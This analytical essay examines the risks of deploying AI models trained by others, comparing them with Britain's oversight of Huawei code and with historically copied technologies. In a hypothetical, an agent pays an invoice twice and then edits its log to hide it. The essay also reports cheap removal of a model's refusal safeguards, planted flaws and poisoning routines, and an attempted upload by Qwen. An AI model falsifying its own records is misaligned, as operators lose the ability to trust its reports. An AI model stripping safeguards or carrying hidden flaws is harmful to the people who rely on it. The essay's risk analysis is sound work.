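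The inspectors could give even limited assurance only because they knew the equipment already in Britain in detail. The Board warned that this knowledge might not apply to new products, because Huawei's teams worked so differently from one another. A deployer that adopts every new release of an AI model faces the same difficulty every few months.

### What the centre achieved

The centre found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018 and considerably more in 2019. It normally reported them to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, though in 2019 it withheld the details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while Britain prepared for it. The operators could then protect themselves without waiting for Huawei to fix the problems.

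The centre also had to inspect Huawei's repairs. In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment that were reachable from an ordinary user's connection. Huawei fixed them on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other layers of protection. Without the centre, the operators might well have installed the repair and believed they were safer.

During 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported to it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Only a quarter of the many circuit boards that used the old operating system still had to be dealt with. But the inspectors were much less successful at changing the company. The centre kept finding new problems, and the Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

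Their independence also had limits. In 2020 a contractual matter restricted which products the NCSC could choose to inspect. The Board objected, since an auditor who cannot choose what to examine may miss the most serious problems.

### Huawei's response and the end of the arrangement

Huawei (2019) welcomed the 2019 report as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors. This overstated the findings, because the NCSC had given its opinion only of the defects the centre found, and the inspectors could not yet show that they had read the code the networks were running. Huawei was more modest in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), where it accepted that the concerns were serious and pointed to a $2 billion programme to improve its software.

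Huawei had a better argument about fairness. Guo Ping, its rotating chairman, pointed out that no other supplier let outsiders examine its source code so closely, and that another company's equipment had cut off data services on the British network O2 for almost a day in December 2018. Without similar inspections of Huawei's rivals, the Board's reports cannot show whether Huawei's code was worse than theirs.

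A change in American policy ended the arrangement in its original form. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop suppliers from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC expected Huawei either to redesign its products around other companies' chips or to develop new tools for making its own, which would normally take decades. It doubted that the centre could inspect the results, however many people the centre hired. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending equipment to the centre, because the centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. In November Huawei moved the centre to a separate company.

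In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. It has since replaced the Huawei oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Could anyone match a model's training to its weights?

A developer's account of its training is a little like Huawei's source code, and the released weights are like the binary. But source code specifies what the program should do, whereas a technical report usually leaves out most of what went into training. Suppose a developer handed over all its data, code and random numbers. An auditor who repeated the training would probably still get different weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions then matters. If a computer keeps only three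 significant figures,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

When thousands of chips work in parallel, this order can vary between runs, and small differences can grow over a long training run. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the auditor would also need compatible hardware and software.

Repeating the training would be expensive as well. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If an auditor had 1,000 chips that each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job would take

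3.3 × 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 95 days.

A spot check would take less computation. With a model like the Allen Institute's Olmo, an auditor could repeat the short stretch of training between two of the published intermediate copies and check whether the result is close to the second copy. This might catch a developer that had lied about the data in that stretch, but it would not catch a poisoned document that the developer had overlooked, because the auditor would train on the same document.

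The deployer of an open-weight model has one advantage over the inspectors in Banbury, because it can test the exact file it will run and confirm with a fingerprint that nobody has changed it. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the Banbury centre had to analyse each one.

### How three American companies use Chinese models

Companies that adopt open-weight models seldom publish how they vet them. Some evidence comes from a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool.

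The committees' report is a political document. Both chairmen are Republicans, and the release announcing it, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says in its title that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. But the committees did obtain documents and briefings from all three companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the committees did not accuse any of the companies in those pages of breaking the law.

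Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The committees accepted that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China. DoorDash told the committees that its staff had tried or downloaded models from at least six Chinese companies. It had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. Neither account describes the tests a model had to pass.

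Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models, or just to check for known weaknesses in Moonshot's, would not have known to look at Composer 2.

The committees warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their evidence includes reports that some of these models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. An ordinary coding test would miss this effect if its prompts never mentioned such a subject, but the studies behind the claim are weak. The committees also reported that Z.AI's newest open model refused about 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after a modification to its safeguards that cost an estimated $4,400.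 Criminals who hold the weights therefore pose a serious danger, but that danger would be the same if Airbnb had never used a Chinese model.

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee argue in their foreword that companies that adopt a model also bring in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. That is also true of American models, but the inquiry did not cover whether the three companies vetted American models any better.

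None of the companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report. When the committees first wrote to DoorDash, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have a point about costs, since the committees' own report says that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the report, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money at the start. Airbnb's use of American servers suggests that at least one company gave security some thought, though such servers may also have been the convenient choice.

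### Protection without the rationale

A deployer that can't find out why a model behaves as it does can still limit the damage. It can begin by recording each model's provenance: the exact file and its fingerprint, the base model, every later change and who made it, and the products that use the model. Huawei's 70 copies of OpenSSL show the need for such a record, because a company can't fully fix a newly found vulnerability in a component until it knows everywhere it uses that component. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials" for the same purpose, but it will work only if suppliers fill it in honestly.

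The deployer can also restrict the model's connections. British operators kept most of their network equipment out of the public's reach, which made Huawei's flaws harder to exploit. The NCSC knew of no case where anyone had exploited the flaws the centre found in 2019. An organisation that runs an AI agent can block all outgoing connections except those on a short list, which would have stopped an upload like the one Qwen attempted. But blocking connections doesn't protect against bad answers, because people and other programs act on what the model writes.

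A company can partly address this by limiting what the model may do. The NCSC advised operators against relying on Huawei to run their networks day to day, even where they kept its equipment. Similarly, a company could let a model suggest refunds but require an employee to approve any above £50, or let it write code but require tests and a human review before the code is used. These limits take staff time, and employees who approve hundreds of sensible suggestions may stop reading them carefully.

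A second supplier protects against a sudden withdrawal or a newly discovered flaw. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* describes supplier diversity as part of Britain's original strategy. A second supplier helps only if it is independent of the first. A company that used one of Moonshot's Kimi models and kept Composer 2 in reserve could have found that both originated with the same developer, and perhaps shared the same flaw.

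### Removal and renamed models

The deployer also needs a plan for removing the model, preferably made before removal becomes difficult. A US House committee warned against Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually provided about $5 billion to "rip and replace" it. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported that British ministers expected removing Huawei from 5G to cost up to £2 billion and delay the new networks by up to two years. The government later adjusted interim deadlines for some operators because meeting the original dates could have caused outages, according to *Huawei legal notices issued*.

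Much of this expense comes from sending engineers to thousands of sites with new equipment. Replacing a model can be far quicker. DoorDash told the committees it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. The new model may need different instructions and will make different mistakes, so software built around the old one may stop working properly. A company can shorten the switch by keeping a tested replacement ready and occasionally sending it real work.

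However, a company first has to know that it has the model. A radio on a mobile mast has a maker's label, a serial number and usually an invoice, and it stays in place until somebody removes it. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, fine-tune it, rename it and build it into a product, and the next company can do the same with the result. The buyer at the end of the chain may see only the last name. Investigators can sometimes identify the base model by comparing weights, but they can't see the weights if the supplier offers its model only through an interface. They then have to rely on clues in the model's behaviour, a leak or the supplier's word.

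### Bans, tests and standards

The House committees recommend barring Chinese-developed models from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver process, from federal systems and contract work. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models, a provenance standard and an American programme to produce competitive open-weight models.

The best reason for a ban is that no test can yet rule out a planted flaw in a large model. A ban also costs much less before a technology has spread than afterwards, as the carriers' experience with Huawei shows. But a ban based on nationality doesn't address accidental flaws in the models it allows, and it may push organisations from models whose weights they can examine to closed ones. Officials would also have to decide what counts as Chinese-developed. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen presumably does, but the answer is less clear for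 Inkling, an American model that learned partly from Kimi's output.

Huawei asked for common standards for all suppliers. This was in its interest, but it was also reasonable, because testing every supplier against the same standards would reveal which ones were unusually bad. Britain eventually passed telecoms security legislation that set requirements meant to improve all suppliers' equipment and also gave the government separate powers over suppliers it considered a particular risk.

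A similar approach would make sense for AI models. Tests and provenance rules could apply to models from every country, and bans could be limited to uses where a single hidden flaw could do great harm that the operator could not easily contain. A model that controls part of a power grid might meet that description, but one that summarises Airbnb's support calls on a server with no outside connection probably would not.

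## The argument from copied technologies, premise by premise

Copied bombers and centrifuges are relevant to AI models only if an argument connects them. It goes roughly like this:

1. People who used copied technology without knowing the reasons for its design met failures that its makers would have avoided.
2. Their ignorance of those reasons helped to cause the failures.
3. Organisations that deploy AI models they did not train lack the corresponding knowledge.
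4. Nothing about AI removes the effect.

So deploying a model that somebody else trained carries an added risk.

The risk is "added" compared with the developer running the same model for the same job. If *R* is the chance of a serious failure in a year,

added risk = R(deployer) − R(developer).

A hospital can't usually ask the developer to do the job instead, because AI companies don't want to run hospitals. It can rent a closed model, download an open one or keep its clerks. So even if the argument is sound, it would give the hospital a reason to take precautions but wouldn't show which option is safest.

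### How people choose their cases

Carroll and Sørensen (2024) write that strategists use analogies widely, although many logicians consider them a weak form of argument. One danger is that people pick the case that already fits their fears. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while deciding whether to intervene in Vietnam on a large scale: "To give in = another Munich." At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson went ahead.

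Someone worried about Chinese AI models will think of the Wenzhou train collision before the successful Soviet copy of the Sidewinder missile. Failures are also better documented than successes. Ariane 5's reused software is described in an inquiry report because the rocket broke up, whereas reused software that works doesn't lead to an inquiry.

Suppose engineers carried out 1,000 projects, half of them with the design rationale and half without it, and 10% of each half failed. Ignorance would have made no difference, but a writer who collected the failures of the uninformed engineers would still have 50 good stories. To measure an effect, one needs

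P(failure | rationale missing) − P(failure | rationale available),

and a collection of disasters supplies neither probability.

Many copies worked, including the Tu-4, the Soviet bomb and the K-13. Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, a magazine essay on industrial espionage, adds several American examples. Samuel Slater memorised the design of British spinning machines, emigrated illegally and rebuilt them. General Electric copied a British jet engine during the Second World War. American engineers then supposedly cut the failure rate of Germany's V-2 rocket from over 30% to under 5%. That improvement may be exaggerated, since the essay gives no source for it and repeats the doubtful story of the Siberian pipeline explosion as fact. Hannas and Chang, who studied how China acquires foreign technology, think its reputation as a copycat is overstated and that it is effective at using foreign work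 to supplement its own research.

These successes don't refute the argument, because the copiers often had help from people who knew the original. Slater had worked in an English mill, Britain handed over the jet engine willingly, and German rocket engineers moved to Texas to work on the V-2. The record probably also leaves out some failures, since a government that abandons a secret copy has reason to keep quiet about it.

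The makers of the originals had failures too. The B-29's engines caught fire, and the Dutch centrifuges broke. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced computer chips, using some parts from older machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Arena notes that ASML took fifteen years to go from its first prototype to reliable production. If the Chinese machine keeps breaking down in its third year, the fair comparison is with ASML's prototype in its third year, not with the machine ASML sells today.

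Ariane 5 and Fogbank are two of the clearest cases in which the reasons behind a design were lost, and neither involved a foreign copier. An AI developer whose experienced staff have left may therefore be in much the same position as a deployer of a model built elsewhere.

### Did the missing reasons cause the failures?

One rough test is to imagine that somebody had given the engineers the complete rationale a year beforehand and changed nothing else.

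| Case | Did the original have the same trouble? | Would the rationale have prevented it? | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 flight 501 | No, the software worked on Ariane 4 | Probably | Nobody ran a test with the new flight path |
| Fogbank | No, the old process worked | Only in part, since nobody had known about the impurity | A dismantled plant and a late factory |
| Iran's IR-1 centrifuge | Yes, the Dutch machines broke too | Perhaps some of it | Poor machining, sanctions and sabotage |
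| al-Hussein missile | Not at its original range | Probably not, since textbooks covered the problem | War, bad welding and a wish for range |
| Wenzhou control unit | There was no single original to compare | No, the fail-safe principle was public | Haste, little testing and calls that failed |
| China's version of the Su-27 fighter | Much less engine trouble | Doubtful, since Russia had taught the assembly | Weak engine industry |

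Only Ariane 5 clearly passes, and a simulated flight would have worked just as well there.

Iran and Pakistan both built the same centrifuge from a stolen design, and Pakistan did much better, which makes them close to a natural experiment. If neither country knew why the centrifuge was designed as it was, that lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. However, Pakistan's A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, so he may have known some of the reasons.

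Weak industry can ruin a copy even when the copier has good information. According to Arena, this is why many Soviet computer chips were defective. Soviet spies obtained detailed Western designs, but the factories lacked precision tools and had little incentive to improve what they made.

Haste is harder to separate from ignorance, because an organisation in a hurry neither asks why a design is the way it is nor tests it properly. So ignorance and accidents will appear together even if better testing alone would have prevented the accidents. But political pressure doesn't always lead to failure, since Tupolev's team worked in fear of Beria and delivered a good bomber.

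Missing reasons therefore probably contributed to some failures but were seldom enough to cause them on their own. Only some of the other causes apply to AI. Deployers don't need precision tools to copy a model file, but they can rush just as a railway ministry can.

### Four deployers on the same day

In a hypothetical case, four operators use the same model as an agent to pay invoices: the model's developer, a customer who pays to use it through the developer's interface, a company that downloaded the weights, and a state that stole them. No real model would reach all four this way, because the state could download the weights instead of stealing them, but the example lets us compare operators who know different amounts about the same model. The agent pays an invoice twice, then edits its log to show a single payment.

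Each operator will want to know whether this has happened before. The developer can search its test records and its customers' traffic, and may find that the model began editing logs after a change to the rewards. The customer has only its own logs but can ask the developer. A bank with a large contract might speak to an engineer within hours, while a dentist's surgery might get a link to a help page. The downloader can search public forums, but nobody there is obliged to answer.

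The state can read the same forums but can't describe its own incident there without revealing itself. If the developer never released the model, the forums might not discuss it at all. For example, Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that Anthropic's Mythos model was not available for China to try, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do.

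The developer's wider view matters most for rare faults. Suppose the agent does this once in a million tasks and an office gives it 1,000 tasks a day. The office will see the fault about once every three years and will probably dismiss it as a glitch. A developer that sees the traffic of 10,000 such offices will see ten cases a day.

The downloader and the state are better placed than the customer to reproduce the fault, because they can restore the exact file and give it the same invoice 10,000 times. The customer can repeat the invoice only while the developer leaves the model unchanged. The developer also has earlier versions of the model, so it can look for the stage of training at which the fault appeared, but it may still be unable to say what inside the model caused the fault.

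The state also has to consider that somebody may have planted the fault. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026 included a routine meant to poison models built to copy the company's product.

All four can stop using the agent, but only the developer can switch it off for other people. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* points out that this power comes from the customer's contract, not the model, so it covers only the developer's own customers. If several companies each modified the downloader's copy before it was downloaded, any of them could have introduced the fault. Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains also make it hard to establish who is responsible.

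So all three outside operators lack the developer's knowledge, but this matters least for a customer whose developer helps when asked. That customer may be safer than the downloader despite knowing less about the model. A customer whose developer doesn't help has no access to the model file either.

### What a thief would get

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish stealing a model's weights from stealing know-how. Someone who steals the weights can run and fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research, and may be able to work out a few of the techniques behind it. Stealing a new training method doesn't provide a model, but the thief can use the method on every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers.

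Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who had learned the technique before it was published could have made any language model they were able to train much more useful.

Stolen weights also lose their value faster than good know-how. The RAND study cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a rival could match a stolen model two years later with

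2^(−24/8) = 1/8

of the computing that an equally good model needed at the time of the theft.

Neither kind of theft is likely to bring much safety knowledge. The study defines know-how by its value for making AI systems more efficient, capable or easy to deploy, and a spy with limited time would presumably look for that first. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call, but a record of 10,000 strange answers is too long to leak that way. A hacker who wanted the record could copy it from a server.

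Lohn draws a similar distinction for chip-making machines. Stolen designs are useful, but keeping such a machine running when things go wrong takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads. Lohn warns that companies are now digitizing this knowledge for AI agents to use, which makes it easier to steal. If AI developers do the same, a thief might get the record of past failures along with the model's weights.

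A thief also has to build the system around the model. According to a summary in 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert argues that downloading weights does not reproduce a model's real-world effectiveness without the necessary computing power and software tools. This limits the threat somewhat, but it also creates a safety problem for the thief, because a thief that connects the stolen model to its own tools will be running a combination that even the developer has never tested.

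### The case for open weights

Some features of AI reduce the disadvantage of using a model that someone else trained, and advocates of open weights emphasise several of them. Their best-known recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights let an organisation control its own data, test and adapt a model to its needs, and avoid depending on one provider. The organisation can use cheap, specialised models for most work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Open weights also create competition among developers, cloud companies and application makers.

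On safety, they argue that defenders need models about as capable as attackers' models, and that a broad community of researchers can find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think a ban would be the wrong response.

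The argument about scrutiny is a good one, even though many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models and so have an interest in the outcome. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers of open weights seriously, write that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. CrowdStrike, for example, could test R1 for insecure code because it could run the weights itself. CrowdStrike and Cohere both signed the letter, so a company can evidently publish worrying findings about one open model and still support open weights in general.

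The letter relies on its own historical analogy to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is reasonable for cost and competition but weaker for security, because programmers can read source code and nobody can read weights in the same way. Serious mistakes can go unnoticed even in readable code. The maintainers of OpenSSL, the encryption library that Huawei had copied so many times, missed the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

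Ownership matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which takes no position on whether to restrict open weights, argues that they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Customers of a closed model can suddenly lose access to it, as happened when the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The essay also estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed frontier, while Hugging Face's November estimate was two to five months. By the time deployers can download an open model with a certain ability, people have already used closed models with that ability for months. Some of the failures will be public, and deployers can learn about safety from them, but they won't learn about faults specific to the open model this way.

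Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and argues that calls to restrict Chinese open models typically cite national security "with little to no supporting evidence". That fairly describes the evidence for planted flaws, but it is too dismissive of CAISI's tests, which found real weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Still, the later results for GLM-5.2 give little reason to blame those weaknesses on the country of origin.

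### What makes AI harder to deploy safely

A deployer can cheaply test as many copies of an AI model as it likes, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the history of copied machines carries over to AI. But it can test only the situations it thinks of, and people use general-purpose models for almost anything. An engineer could describe a rocket's planned flight in a few pages, while a town council that puts an assistant on its website to answer parking questions may find that residents ask it about their medication.

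When a model is copied widely, such an oversight spreads with it, just as a weakness to jailbreaks spreads from a base model to the models built on it. Copied machines could also share a design flaw, but each one took time to build, so users had some chance to notice the flaw before it spread.

Agents add to the difficulty because they take many steps before anyone looks at the result. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, a 200-step task goes wrong about 2% of the time. Older machines also acted without human approval, as Ariane 5's guidance units did when they shut themselves down, but they followed fixed instructions. An agent can choose a method that neither its developer nor its deployer considered.

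Developers face this too. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own models' training records and still did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face or the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Open-ended use and autonomy therefore raise *R* for both developer and deployer, and do not obviously widen the gap between the two.

The claim that nothing about AI removes the effect is too strong. A careful deployer with the model's weights, a narrow task and plenty of tests might remove most of it. A careless deployer benefits little from these advantages and may give an agent access to its bank account on the first day.

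### Likenesses and differences

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes a method for checking historical comparisons that Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published in 1986. They advised decision-makers to sort their beliefs about a situation into known, unclear and presumed, and then to list how the situation resembled the past case and how it differed. May thought that people who could not name at least three similarities and three differences needed to discuss the matter further.

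Someone who has a copied machine or a downloaded model usually lacks the developer's data and failure records. How thoroughly deployers test is unclear, because few of them publish their methods. The claim that better records would prevent many failures is mostly an assumption.

The holder of a copied technology and the deployer of a model built elsewhere both have a working system without the reasons behind it. Both may use it in conditions its makers didn't plan for, and both are often in a hurry. But the model file is an exact copy, its parts have no purposes that an engineer can identify by inspection, it is cheap to test, and its range of uses is far wider. The comparison easily passes May's test, but that test doesn't determine how much each likeness or difference should count. For a careful deployer, cheap testing could outweigh all the likenesses together.

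Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that such comparisons can provide concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ. Hatz also found that we can learn from understanding why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The copied machines can be useful in the same way. An engineer who has read about Ariane 5 knows to ask which of a model's safeguards depend on the developer's own service, however often copies actually fail.

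Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Here the most useful evidence would be the number of incidents with one open-weight model, run on similar work by its developer and by organisations that downloaded it. Suppose the true rates were two serious incidents per million tasks for the developer and four for the downloaders. With a million tasks each, one would expect two incidents and four, which could easily be chance. With ten million each, one would expect 20 and 40, a gap of 20 with a standard deviation of about

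√(20 + 40) ≈ 7.7,

which would be fairly convincing. Developers such as DeepSeek, which run their own services as well as releasing weights, could supply their half of the figures. The other half is scattered among thousands of deployers, many of whom have probably never counted.
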